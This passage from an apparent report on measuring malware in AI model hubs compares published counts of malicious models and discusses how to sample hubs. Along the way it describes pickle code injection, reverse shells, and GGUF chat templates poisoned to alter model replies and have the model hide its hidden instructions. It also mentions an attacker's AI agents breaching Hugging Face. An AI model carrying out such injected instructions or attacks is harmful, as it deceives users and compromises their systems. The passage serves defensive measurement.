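| Digregorio and colleagues | 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from repositories last updated in 2025 | 23 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Ali and Case | 105,000 Hugging Face models uploaded in spring 2026 | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |

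The rates differ less when similar file formats are compared. MalHug found 91 malicious models in the Ant Group mirror, all in pickle-based or Keras formats. The mirror held about 380,000 instances of those formats, so the rate was about 1 in 4,200, not far from the 1 in 3,400 that Digregorio and colleagues found in similar formats. The rate for the 2024 tracer stands out, but it depends on nine copies of one payload, and Casey and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 12,973 models. It is also unclear whether any of these samples represents the whole hub.

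Running a model shows only what it does on the test machine. ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 files labelled malicious in a test collection. Most of these did nothing harmful, but five needed packages that the test machine lacked and four worked only on Windows. All three teams tested on Linux, which is a serious gap because the two GGUF campaigns of November 2026 targeted Windows.

A Windows machine would not have helped much with those campaigns, because the poisoned templates worked through the model's replies. No system call would have revealed them until a user or an agent ran the command. RE-MOAT's search did not include GGUF files, and ModelShield did not support them.

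### Files that an attacker could alter

Casey and colleagues also tested whether they could inject code into model files themselves, and their 96% success rate is easy to mistake for an infection rate. They took the 4,023 most downloaded of the 555,755 repositories on Hugging Face in March 2024. These held 22,834 model files, of which 13,466 (59%) were in formats the researchers classed as unsafe. They could attempt an attack on 10,528 of these. They loaded each model, added an instruction to create a small text file, saved the altered copy and loaded it again. The text file appeared in 10,096 cases (96%).

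The researchers did not release the altered copies, and the originals were presumably clean. The test shows that pickle-based formats do nothing to stop someone adding code, which follows from how they work. Most of the 4% of files that failed would not load because a library was missing or was the wrong version, and none failed because the format blocked the added code.

The 96% also includes 1,901 files in ONNX, a format that Zhao and colleagues judged safe from code injection. In these files, the payload was in the descriptive metadata, where it does nothing until the victim or an attacker's script extracts and runs it. Leaving out ONNX and a similar PyTorch format gives 95% (8,190 of 8,604) and limits the finding to files whose payload runs on loading. The paper's summary applies the 96% to Hugging Face models in general, which is too broad because the altered files were 44% of the model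 files in the sample, and the sample contained only popular repositories.

The result is also dated. Most of the altered files were PyTorch models containing a call to a function that runs text as code, and PyTorch's standard loader now refuses such calls by default.

### Code that comes with the model

Casey and Santos also worked with Siddiq and others on a study of the code that repositories supply for building their models. The researchers counted a repository as having custom code if it had the tag "custom_code" or contained files whose names suggested it. By that rule, 1.74% of repositories on Hugging Face had custom code, compared with 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope. All the repositories on OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub counted, but there were only 16 and 26 of them, respectively, and the researchers had decided in advance to include everything on OpenMMLab. About 46,000 repositories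 qualified in total, and 64% of those on Hugging Face were for generating text.

Repositories also contain old scripts and utilities that never run when the model loads. The researchers therefore traced function calls, starting from the files that the loading software opens first, which cut the number of Python files from 128,487 to 67,009. They scanned these with three tools that look for insecure code (Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL) and with 7,657 YARA rules for signs of malware. The table gives the share of custom-code repositories in which each tool found something.

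| Hub | Repositories with custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 7.70% | 4.60% | 5.16% | 6.98% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 31.92% | 4.54% | 0.50% | 0.39% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 6.73% | 15.94% | 5.04% | 6.26% |

The tools gave conflicting results on which hub is worst. OpenCSG did very badly in Bandit's scan but was the cleanest of the three in the others. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings were *assert* statements, which stop a program when some condition fails and are common in research code. Over 98% of CodeQL's alerts there came from one rule about careless comparison of secrets such as passwords. Code for language models is full of variables with "token" in their names, meaning a piece of text, and the rule probably flags many of these as security tokens.

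Among the more important findings, Bandit flagged 3,803 places on Hugging Face where code downloads from the hub unsafely, mostly without fixing the version. If code in one repository downloads from another this way, checking the first would not reveal a later change in the second. Semgrep found 1,557 uses of pickle in PyTorch code and 494 uses of a function that runs text as code. An attacker might exploit these weaknesses, but honest developers may have written all of them.

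The malware rules did not give a count of infections either. On Hugging Face, 83% of the YARA matches were for a file format used in 3D engineering drawings. The scanned files were Python source code, so the rule presumably matches some ordinary phrase. The next most common matches were for code that checks whether it is running on a virtual machine, which malware does to avoid analysis but harmless software does too. According to the paper's results section, the matches mostly identify file types and environments and are not clear evidence of malware. The conclusion nevertheless calls the virtual-machine checks malicious code, but the results section is more reliable. Siddiq and colleagues also ran four scanners that look for malware in model files, and found nothing in the code that runs on loading.

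Restricting the search to that code makes sense for measuring the danger of *trust_remote_code*, but it leaves out scripts that the user starts by hand, such as the one the fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 relied on. This kind of analysis also cannot fully follow code that Python assembles or imports while running, so Siddiq and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on security exposure.

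### Look-alike names

Attackers on software sites often register a name that differs by a letter or two from a popular package's and wait for people to mistype it, which is called typosquatting. Li, Zhao and colleagues looked for it among models in *Exploring Typo Squatting Threats in the Hugging Face Ecosystem* (2025). They compared the names of 1,020,755 models with those of the 100 most downloaded and found 1,574 potentially malicious look-alikes. Of these, 10.4% (about 164 models) had suspicious and harmful characteristics.

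The 164 look-alikes amount to roughly 1 model in 6,200. The Ant Group search found malicious code at almost the same rate, 1 in 6,300 non-empty repositories, but the agreement is a coincidence, because a harmless copy of a model can have a misleading name, and most of the malicious files in the other studies did not rely on one. The look-alikes do not belong in a total of infected models until somebody has opened and checked their files.

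Names are also weaker evidence for models than for other software. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how developers name models, points out that small name changes, which are a warning sign in packages, are normal in models.

*I see models being a whole other thing* concludes that the usual typosquatting detectors would catch some attacks on models but miss those that exploit this habit. The Mir2k attacker named an empty repository DeepSeek-V4, which is one character away from the real DeepSeek-V3, but the name of a genuine successor would be too. Comparing names with those of the 100 most downloaded models also does little to detect imitations of less popular ones.

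Li and colleagues also compared 219,812 datasets with the 100 top trending ones and found 625 look-alikes. In a sample of these, 42.2% showed signs of deliberate impersonation. Among 127,011 organisation names, 302 resembled another organisation's, and 4.8% of those, about 15, showed explicit malicious intent. The list of organisation names is the shortest of the three but may be the most useful to a defender. A model can legitimately have nearly the same name as another, but there are fewer innocent explanations for an account with almost the same name as a well-known laboratory.

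## Why do published counts range from five models to tens of thousands?

Each academic search confirmed fewer than a hundred malicious models, while security companies have reported both far more and far fewer. Protect AI, which sells a scanner for model files, reported problems in 51,700 models in April 2025, and Düzgün reported five infected models in November 2026. Both had scanned more than a million repositories on Hugging Face. Their results come to about 37,000 and 1.5 per million repositories, a 24,000-fold difference that comes mostly from what the companies decided to count.

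### Protect AI: files that can run code

Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value* (2024) reports a scan of more than 400,000 Hugging Face models with ModelScan, the company's free scanner. The scan found 3,354 models that use functions able to run arbitrary code when someone loads or uses the model. Hugging Face's own checks had not marked 1,347 of these as unsafe.

The 3,354 models are a mixed group. One had a Lambda layer that downloaded and ran a program, which is an attack by any definition. Two others had the word "test" in their names. Protect AI also lists a model that generates in-between video frames as an example of a model that can run code, but does not accuse its uploader of wrongdoing.

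By April 2025 Hugging Face was using Guardian, Protect AI's commercial scanner. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and raised 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, nearly seven per model. Guardian flags the ability to run arbitrary code whatever the author intended, because attackers can make a payload look innocent. This is a reasonable rule for a company deciding what to let onto its computers, since wrongly blocking a harmless model does little harm, but the resulting count doesn't measure how many models are infected. Hugging Face's help page *Third-party scanner* notes that code found inside model weights "is not always malicious".

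The flagged share was more than four times as high in 2025 as in 2024, but Protect AI changed scanners and added new kinds of checks between those years, so the two figures don't measure a trend.

### JFrog: harmful payloads, and some that only look harmful

JFrog looks for harmful payloads and tries to discard harmless code. Its scanner checks new Hugging Face uploads several times a day. *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* (2024) reports that JFrog had found around 100 malicious models by February 2024, after removing false positives. JFrog describes these models as having real, harmful payloads, but adds that most "malicious" payloads on the hub are attempts by researchers and bug hunters to show that they can run code, for example by opening the calculator.

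JFrog gave the technology site Ars Technica a much smaller number, calling 10 of the models "truly malicious" in the version of the story that l33tdawg (2024) reposted. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that around 20% of the 100 opened a reverse shell. If so, JFrog left about half of the reverse shells out of its ten. It may have excluded those that connected to an address where nobody was listening, since it objects most strongly to payloads that contact a real address.

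Even the ten may not all have been attacks. The model that worried JFrog most opened a reverse shell to an address on a South Korean research network. JFrog ran the payload on a decoy computer filled with fake secrets, and the other side accepted the connection but dropped it a day later without sending a command. Another account published the same payload with a different address, and its page told people not to download the model. The ten "research" models in the Ant Group mirror fit the same pattern, and Casey and colleagues found nine copies of nearly the same code. Three of the counts from 2024 may therefore depend heavily on one small group of uploads.

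JFrog (2025) announced in March that Hugging Face would display its scan results, and said it had found 25 malicious models that no other scanner on the hub had identified. That count excludes models that other scanners also caught, so it does not measure the total.

A blog post that JFrog (2025) published the same day describes two models that other scanners had misjudged. One contained no payload but fetched a second, malicious model when it loaded. Anyone counting would have to decide whether that is one infected model or two. The other opened the Windows calculator, and JFrog saw "clear malicious intent" in it. But the account that uploaded it, MustEr, is one JFrog had credited to its own research team a year earlier. JFrog's product documentation page *Detecting Malicious AI Models* also uses an upload from that account as its example of a malicious package. So at least some of what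 JFrog calls malicious is probably its own demonstration material.

The newest count, from JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026), is 495 malicious models on Hugging Face in 2025 with "live payloads", including reverse shells, theft of login details and system commands. Hugging Face gained 1.4 million models that year, so the rate was about 350 per million if all 495 were new. This count is the hardest to interpret because the methodology section gives no rule for separating tests from attacks. Opening the calculator is a system command, so a harmless test that does only that could be included. About 50 of the 495 were "truly malicious" if the share was the same as in early 2024.

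### Three scans of GGUF models: none, 24 and five

In 2026 three people or teams searched GGUF models for poisoned templates. *Trust at Inference Time*, by Hodgkinson of the data-analysis software company Splunk, covered the 156,838 GGUF models that Hugging Face listed that January. His program read roughly the first 20 MB of each file, enough for the metadata. After merging duplicates, he inspected about 50 templates and found nothing malicious. He called template poisoning "a plausible but currently unexploited risk".

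Merging duplicates is sensible, but it could have hidden a poisoned template from Hodgkinson. Such a template is likely to be rare, and he would never have read it if the merging treated it as a minor variant of a common one. Three months later, Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates, although in a much larger set of files.

*Canary*, an audit from the first half of 2026 with no named author, covered 185,000 GGUF models and found 24 dangerous templates. Twenty of them would run commands on the user's computer, but only in software with the 2024 flaw that let templates escape isolation. The other four changed what the model said under certain conditions. One of these, from a repository with "test" in its name, inserted a link into the conversation and told the model not to mention the hidden instructions.

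*Canary* claims zero false positives but also describes its findings as prompts for review and says they don't prove a model malicious. Both can be true only if it counts only flagged templates without the dangerous construct as false positives. In that case, far fewer than 24 could be attacks.

Düzgün's November scan, which found the five infected models, covered all of Hugging Face. According to ThreatRoundup, he parsed 572,184 templates. Even if each came from a different repository, more than four fifths of the 3,273,389 repositories had no template for him to check. He also looked for extra bytes at the end of GGUF files.

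It is unclear why his total leaves out the 24 earlier templates. Hugging Face may have removed some, and he may have excluded the 20 that depend on the old flaw. Either way, the counts of none, 24 and five are not evidence that attacks rose and then fell.

### The counts side by side

The table lists the company and academic results from the highest rate to the lowest. JFrog did not publish a total for its 2024 and March 2025 counts, so the rates marked with an asterisk use other counts of the hub from about the same time: 555,755 repositories from Casey and colleagues, and 1.41 million from Protect AI.

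| Source | Number | Out of | Date | What it counts | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 51,700 models | 1.41 million repositories | April 2025 | Flagged, mainly for being able to run code | 36,700 |
| Siddiq and colleagues | 36,697 repositories | 2,107,935 repositories | Probably autumn 2025 | Exposure: custom code | 17,400 |
| Protect AI | 3,354 models | Over 400,000 models | January 2024 | Exposure: functions that can run code | Just under 8,400 |
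| Casey and colleagues | 14 files | 12,973 models | 2024 | Confirmed, including likely tests | 1,080 |
| Ali and Case | 41 models | 105,000 Hugging Face models | Spring 2026 | Confirmed, including likely tests | 390 |
| JFrog | 495 models | 1.4 million new models | 2025 | Malicious by JFrog's judgement | 350 |
| Digregorio and colleagues | 23 files | 77,974 files | 2025 | Confirmed malicious | 295 |
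| JFrog | About 100 models | 555,755 repositories* | February 2024 | Harmful payloads, including likely tests | 180* |
| *Canary* | 24 templates | 185,000 GGUF models | First half of 2026 | Dangerous templates, intent unknown | 130 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 91 models | 705,991 repositories | 2024 | Confirmed, including proofs of concept | 130 |
| Düzgün | 5 models | 226,310 GGUF repositories | November 2026 | Confirmed and online | 22 |
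| JFrog, via l33tdawg | 10 models | 555,755 repositories* | Early 2024 | "Truly malicious" | 18* |
| JFrog | 25 models | 1.41 million repositories* | March 2025 | Malicious and missed by other scanners | 18* |
| Düzgün | 5 models | 3,273,389 repositories | November 2026 | Confirmed and online | 1.5 |
| Hodgkinson | 0 models | 156,838 GGUF models | January 2026 | Malicious templates | 0 |

The three highest rates measure what a model could do. Every count meant to identify malicious models is about 1,100 per million or lower.

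### From 37,000 per million to 1.5

**Some counts include any model with risky code, while others include only malicious models.** In the Ant Group mirror, 3,960 hits on risky functions in model files yielded 91 malicious models, or about 44 hits for each one. If Protect AI's flags had the same proportion of real cases, its 36,700 per million would shrink to about 840. JFrog's claim that more than 96% of the "unsafe" labels on pickle models are false alarms implies a similar reduction, by a factor of at least 25.

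**Attacks or tests.** Applying JFrog's cut from about 100 models to 10 would reduce the 840 to 84. Ali and Case cut even more steeply, from 41 models to the two they called real malware. A harm estimate should leave out a model that opens the calculator, but a scanner test should include it, because a real attack could use the same method. Reverse shells to a working outside address belong in both counts.

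Published counts differ partly because some cover files, others versions or repositories. Protect AI scanned about three versions per repository and doesn't say whether a model counts as flagged if only an old version had a problem. If the 51,700 flagged models are versions, the rate is about 11,600 per million versions instead of 36,700 per million repositories. News reports tend to ignore these distinctions. The Next Web (2026) wrote that Protect AI had examined "more than four million models", but that is the number of versions. It also presented the figures as evidence that the problem had grown, though they were then 13 months old.

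Counts depend partly on whether they include every model ever published or only those still online. Düzgün's scan would have found none of its five models on 20 November, before the attackers uploaded them, or on 30 November. Hugging Face had removed them all by the 29th, according to 黃's Hong Kong news article *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*. But *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (Help Net Security, 2025) reports that two reverse-shell models ReversingLabs found in early 2025 had apparently been online for more than eight months. The researcher who found them thought they looked more like proofs of concept.

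The number online at any time is roughly the number that appear per day multiplied by the average number of days they stay up. JFrog's 495 models in a year is about 1.4 a day. If each lasted three days, like the reverse shell that Ali and Case caught, about four would be online at once. If each lasted eight months, there would be about 330. A yearly total in the hundreds and a one-day count of five could therefore both be right, even under the same definition of malicious.

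**One kind of infection or all kinds.** Düzgün's scan did not cover every kind of malware on Hugging Face. It would have missed the pickle and Keras attacks that make up all 91 models in the Ant Group study. It would also have missed the seven repositories of May 2026 that hid their malicious code in a loader script, even if they had still been online. His rate rises from 1.5 to 22 per million when the denominator includes only GGUF repositories.

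These corrections cover most of the gap. Excluding likely false alarms and tests lowers Protect AI's rate to about 84 per million, compared with Düzgün's 22 for GGUF. Removals and the narrower search could explain the remaining factor of four. This reconstruction is rough, because the proportions come from different scanners and years, and applying them to Guardian's flags is a guess. The published numbers can be compatible, but the reconstruction does not establish either 84 or 22 as the true rate.

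### Malware on a hub but outside the models

Criminals also use hubs as free storage and advertising space. The Android campaign of January 2026 began with a fake antivirus app called TrustBastion. Once installed, it demanded an update and fetched a malicious app from a Hugging Face repository. TechRadar reports that the campaign made more than 6,000 commits, or saved changes, in less than a month, and that a new repository appeared after the takedown. A count of versions would include thousands of malicious items from this one operation, while a count of repositories would include only a couple, and none of these items would be an infected model.

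Counting the fake game-cheat pages of November 2026 as infected models would distort the statistics even more. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (2026) describes at least 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, which are pages that host small applications, and at least 201 model repositories, some with spoofed pages and others empty. The Spaces sent visitors to GitHub, a site for sharing code, and from there to an outside website that told them to copy and run a command, which installed a program for stealing passwords. Neither the Spaces nor the model repositories contained the malware, so they belong in a count of malicious advertising. Adding the 201 repositories to Düzgün's five would raise his total about fortyfold without adding any infected models.

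VPN Central's *Malicious npm package abused Hugging Face* (2026) describes a harmful JavaScript package that downloaded its payloads from a public Hugging Face repository and sent stolen files to private datasets there. The infection started with the package, so the case belongs in the statistics for JavaScript software.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face should also be left out of the count, because the malicious dataset used in it targeted the company's own servers. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), an attacker's AI agents uploaded the dataset, exploited flaws in the system that processes uploads and stole internal credentials. Hugging Face said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models.

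A workable rule is to count a repository only if someone who downloads it as a model and follows its instructions gets malicious code or hidden instructions from it. By this rule, the imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter counts because the loader script was part of the download, even though the final payload came from elsewhere. Mir2k's 12 repositories don't count because they are empty, even if their names are suspicious.

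JFrog's figures for npm, the main site for JavaScript packages, show how much mass uploads can dominate a total. In 2025 one campaign there published about 80,000 packages with no direct payload for users, while another leaked 83,000 secrets with eight packages.

### Who publishes the numbers

Most of these figures come from companies that sell scanners, and alarming figures help to sell those products. Protect AI ended its 2024 article criticising Hugging Face's checks by recommending its own scanner, Guardian. In the press release for the 2026 report, JFrog (2026) quotes its chief executive saying that companies need one system to check every model, and that "This is what JFrog was built to deliver."

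But commercial interest doesn't always push a count upwards. JFrog markets its scanner as accurate, so it benefits when rivals' flags turn out to be false alarms and when its own scanner finds something they missed. Hodgkinson's result of zero suits Splunk well enough, because his article shows Splunk's software reducing a huge dataset to a short list.

The interest is clearer in how companies present the risk. JFrog's summary says that 53% of organisations run AI models themselves, "pulling from Hugging Face and similar public registries" where it had found the 495. In the detailed survey results, only 19% mainly run open models from such sites, while 23% run models they trained themselves and 11% run commercial ones. Using the larger figure makes the 495 models seem relevant to almost three times as many organisations.

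JFrog's rates of about 180 and 350 per million are within the range found by academic searches, 130 to 1,080. This is some evidence that JFrog has not inflated its rates much, but it is weaker because the 2024 studies probably found many of the same files.

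## How should a model hub be sampled, and what do samples miss?

Infected models are so rare that a random sample of a thousand would usually include none, even on a hub with hundreds of them. Researchers therefore need far larger samples than the thousand or so people pollsters use to estimate how common an opinion is across a whole country. They also have to allow for models that no sample can reach.

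### How many models it takes to find one

If a share p of a hub's models is infected, one model picked at random is clean with probability 1 − p. A random sample of n models is entirely clean with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of at least one infected model = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models among 705,991, a rate p of about 0.00013, or 1 in 7,760. At that rate, a sample must include about 23,000 models to have a 95% chance of finding at least one malicious model. The table compares this rate with the rate among GGUF repositories in Düzgün's scan of November 2026, about 1 in 45,000.

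| Random sample | Chance of at least one at 1 in 7,760 | Chance of at least one at 1 in 45,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 383 | 5% | 1% |
| 4,023 | 40% | 9% |
| 12,973 | 81% | 25% |
| 23,000 | 95% | 40% |
| 136,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The formula assumes that the hub is much larger than the sample. When a set contains only a few infected models, the chance of catching one depends on the share of the set scanned. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of five infected models, a researcher must scan 45% of the set, whether it holds 226,000 repositories or three million. When so much must be scanned, it makes sense to scan everything, as Düzgün did.

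Finding one infected model is also much easier than estimating how many there are. A sample of 23,000 models would contain three infected ones on average. If it contained exactly three, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1 in 37,000 to 1 in 2,600. To estimate the total in the Ant Group mirror to within 20%, a researcher would have to scan about half of it.

### The rule of three

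If a random sample of n models contains no infected ones, the 95% upper bound on the infection rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is the rate p at which a sample of that size would be entirely clean only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, so pn is about 3. After 3,000 clean random draws, the infection rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

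The rule assumes that the models were sampled at random and that the check misses nothing. Hodgkinson found no malicious template in 156,838 GGUF models, which would give an upper bound of 1 in 52,000. But he went through the whole GGUF list of January 2026 rather than a random sample, so the bound applies only to future uploads, and only if they resemble those already there.

Hodgkinson's finding of zero also conflicts with *Canary*, which counted 24 dangerous templates in 185,000 GGUF models a few months later. At that rate, Hodgkinson should have found about 20, and the chance of finding none by luck is far below one in a million. Either most of the 24 appeared after January or the two searches used different criteria for what to flag, and a larger sample would not show which.

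### The sample of 4,023 popular repositories

Casey and colleagues state that their sample of 4,023 repositories gives a 98% confidence level with a 2% margin of error. This normally means that if researchers drew such a sample many times over, the share in the sample would be within two percentage points of the true share in 98% of the draws. The usual formula for the sample size is:

n = z² × q × (1 − q) ÷ m²

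Here z is 2.33 for 98% confidence, q is the share being estimated and m is the margin of error. With m at 0.02 and q at 0.5, the value that requires the largest sample, the formula gives about 3,400. A random sample of 4,023 would therefore be more than large enough.

The sample wasn't random, because it was the 0.7% of repositories with the most downloads. A margin of error measures only the chance variation from random sampling, so it doesn't apply here. Taking the top 40,000 would not have fixed this, because those would still have been the most downloaded repositories.

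Popular repositories seem to differ from the rest. About 38% of the model files in this sample were in pickle-based formats, compared with 55% of the format instances in the Ant Group mirror four months later. Part of the gap may come from counting files in one case and format instances in the other, but a gap would also be expected if well-known developers had moved to safetensors sooner.

Even a true margin of two points would be too wide for counting infections, since it is about 155 times the rate that Zhao and colleagues found. An estimate of zero, plus or minus two points, fits a hub with anywhere from no infected models to 11,000. Casey and colleagues used the 4,023 repositories to study file formats and how easily they could alter the files, and the shares there are large. They looked for malicious models in a separate set of 12,973.

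They did randomly choose the 383 models that they checked by hand in that set. The same formula gives about that sample size for 95% confidence and a five-point margin, but a sample that small suits a common trait, not a rare one. By the rule of three, their tracer could still have missed about 100 files. To be 95% confident that it had missed fewer files than the 14 it found, they would have needed to read about 2,500 files and find them all clean.

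### Models that are not on the list

A random sample also needs a list to draw from, and every public list omits some models. Zhao and colleagues could not open 55,008 models with restricted access. If those were infected at the same rate as the rest, they would include about seven more malicious models, but there is no particular reason to expect that. Requiring people to request access deters casual victims, but it also keeps researchers out, which might suit an attacker targeting one company's staff. Private repositories do not appear on the public list at all, so only Hugging Face could count what is in them.

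The list also included 133,058 empty pages, which have no files to infect. Dropping them before the draw would cut the sample needed for a 95% chance from 23,000 to about 18,900.

Lists also go out of date quickly. Hugging Face grew by about 205,000 models between the March 2024 list that Casey and colleagues used and the July 2024 list of Zhao and colleagues. A sample drawn in July from the March list could not have included these newer models, which made up more than a quarter of those then online.

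About 90,000 of the models that Zhao and colleagues listed in 2024 were on other hubs, and some hubs are hard to sample. Siddiq and colleagues began with the same 15 hubs and kept the five that met four conditions, including a practical way to retrieve information on every repository.

Copies inside companies are even harder to sample. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who replaces files in a mirror or in the cache where a computer keeps its downloaded models. The victim then loads malicious code even though the repository on the hub is clean, so scanning the hub would not reveal it.

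### Models that are online only briefly

If researchers scan a hub every T days and a malicious model is online for L days, with L shorter than T, the chance that a scan catches it is about L/T. In *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, the security researcher halaali198 reports that one model was uploaded on 27 March 2026 and discovered on 30 March, after which Hugging Face removed it. This is apparently the three-day case that Ali and Case describe. A monthly scan would have had a 10% chance of catching it, and would have a 2.5% chance of catching a model that is online for 18 hours.

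Some takedowns are slow. In *Malicious ML Model Report*, the same researcher describes reporting another model on 5 May 2026 and recommending that Hugging Face remove it, so it was evidently still online then. The two reverse-shell models in the Help Net Security article had apparently been up for more than eight months.

A scan on a single day therefore mostly finds malicious models that stay online for a long time. If ten malicious models appear each month and last three days each, and one more appears each month and lasts eight months, then one short-lived model and eight long-lived ones are online on an average day. From this scan, it would seem that malicious models usually last for months, although ten out of eleven are gone within three days.

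This could distort estimates of the kinds of infection as well as their number. The two long-lived models may have been tests, and if tests stay up longer than attacks on real users, a single scan will contain too many of them. A survey can correct for lifetime by weighting each model by one divided by its chance of being caught, so that a three-day model found in a monthly scan counts as ten. But this correction is unreliable when it rests on one or two finds, and it cannot add a kind of attack that the scans never caught.

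Some uploads leave almost no trace. While investigating the fake game-cheat pages of November 2026, JFrog found an earlier wave only because a Hugging Face link pointed to a repository that no longer existed, TechRadar reports. A deleted model would be just as hard to count.

A file can also change after it has passed a scan, as Mir2k's templates did. Scanning the same repositories repeatedly, and most often when they are new, would help catch both short-lived files and late changes. JFrog's figure of 1.4 million new models in 2025 comes to about 3,800 a day. Reading the first 20 MB of one file from each would take about 77 GB a day, which a university group could easily handle. The survey could then check each repository daily for a month and read only the files that had changed. Unlike a single scan, this would show how many models arrived infected, how many became infected later and how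 long each kind lasted.

### Uploads by the same person

One account uploaded ten of the 91 malicious models in the Ant Group mirror. This does not matter to someone who samples repositories at random only to estimate how many are infected that day, because each repository has the same chance of selection, whoever uploaded it.

Whether models share an uploader matters for predicting the rate next year or on another hub, because the rate depends on how many people upload malware and how much each uploads. If 91 people had each uploaded one model, chance variation would put the expected number between roughly 72 and 110. Suppose instead that one person uploaded ten and 81 others uploaded one each. The variance of the total is the sum of the squares of the group sizes, which is 10² + 81 × 1² = 181 instead of 91. The range widens to about 65 to 117, and the 91 models give only as much information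 as 46 independent ones would. The real range is probably wider, because some of the other 81 models may also have shared an uploader.

This problem is worse for small counts. Düzgün's five models came from two accounts, and if one account, timdedid, had uploaded in another week, the count would have been two. Five independent events are compatible with an underlying average of anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7, a sevenfold range. Two events are compatible with an average of anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2, a thirtyfold range.

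Clustering is also a problem if researchers pick accounts at random and scan everything they have uploaded. According to Hodgkinson, a little over 2,500 accounts owned the roughly 219,000 GGUF files on Hugging Face in January 2026, an average of almost 90 each. Scanning a few hundred accounts would cover many files but give researchers very few independent chances of finding an attacker.

### Sampling the riskier groups more heavily

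A better design divides the hub into groups, called strata, and scans a larger share of those where infections are more likely. To estimate the total number of infected repositories, the researcher multiplies the number found in each stratum by the number of repositories each scanned one represents, then adds the results.

File format is an obvious way to divide a hub, since all 91 malicious models in the Ant Group mirror were in pickle-based or Keras formats. But a file's name doesn't reliably show its format. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for pickle files in 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 10,125 files whose extensions suggested pickle. Hugging Face gave no valid scan result for 1,266 of these, and the researchers found that 580 of those did not need pickle to load. A survey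 that relied on the hub's scan labels would have missed the 685 that did, about 7% of all the pickle files in the study.

Account age is a weaker signal. Mir2k's account was only days old when its trap went live, so new accounts deserve extra attention. But attackers can also let accounts age, or perhaps buy old ones. According to TechRadar, the fake game-cheat pages on Hugging Face all went up on one day, but most of the 175 accounts behind them had been registered the year before.

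A hub can also be divided by popularity, but a survey of only popular models would miss most of the known cases. Qin and colleagues examined the 685 unlabelled pickle files and 21 that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe, and classed all 706 as benign. The five GGUF models of November 2026 averaged fewer than 500 downloads each, so a cut-off of 1,000 downloads a month would probably have excluded most of them.

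This example uses invented numbers. A hub has a million repositories, and a research team can scan 41,000 of them. The team counts pickle, Keras and GGUF as risky formats, and accounts less than 30 days old as new.

| Stratum | Repositories | Scanned | Infected models found | Each scanned repository stands for | Estimated infected models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky format, new account | 20,000 | 10,000 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
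| Risky format, older account | 380,000 | 19,000 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Everything else | 600,000 | 12,000 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 41,000 | 32 | – | 100 |

The estimate is 100 infected models, or 1 in 10,000. Without the sampling weights, the team would have divided 32 by 41,000 and reported 780 per million, nearly eight times too many. A simple random sample of the same size would have found only about four infected models instead of 32, leaving the team far fewer to study.

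The total is still uncertain, mostly because of the strata where the team found few or no infected models. The estimate of 60 for new accounts has a 95% range of about 45 to 75. The two infected models found among older accounts could represent a total of 5 to 144. For the stratum where the team found none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 150.

The team therefore used too many of its scans on new accounts if it wanted to estimate the total. Using 5,000 scans there instead of 10,000 would have widened that range to about 35 to 85, but moving the other 5,000 to "everything else" would have lowered that group's upper bound from 150 to 106. Oversampling the riskiest group is the best way to collect malware, but a good estimate of the total also needs many scans in the groups that look safe.

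### Counting by download

Someone who wants to know how risky a typical download is needs a different average. It divides the downloads of infected models by all downloads:

infected share of downloads = downloads of infected models ÷ downloads of all models

A researcher can estimate the infected share of downloads by sampling repositories with probability proportional to their downloads, which is equivalent to sampling downloads at random. By the rule of three, if the researcher found no infected models in 3,000 draws, the 95% upper bound on that share would be about 0.1%.

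Downloads are so concentrated that a survey could cover nearly all of them. According to theCUBE Research, 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. If that holds for the whole hub, scanning about 49,000 of the 3.27 million repositories would be enough. This makes the sample of the 4,023 most downloaded repositories look more sensible. It doesn't represent the whole hub well, but it gives a fair idea of the formats that people were mostly downloading in March 2024.

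Most infected models may well be among those that account for the remaining 0.8% of downloads, so the survey would need a random sample of those as well. Download numbers are also unreliable. The Hacker News reports a suspect figure of 244,000 downloads for the fake OpenAI repository, a hundred times the 2,428 downloads of Düzgün's five models combined. Including that figure would largely determine a download-weighted estimate, so a researcher should publish the estimate with and without such cases.

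Download counts also keep changing. The total was 2,428 on 27 November 2026, and 黃 reports that it had reached 2,807 by the 29th. A survey that recorded downloads on the day of the scan would have been 14% short two days later.

### What scanning costs

The Ant Group mirror held 179.4 TB, including datasets, and its average repository was only about 0.2 GB. The server that kept it up to date had 256 TB of disk space. The GGUF repositories of November 2026 held 2.56 petabytes according to Faisal, enough to fill ten such servers, and averaged 11.3 GB each. Downloading a random 23,000 of them in full would transfer about 260 TB.

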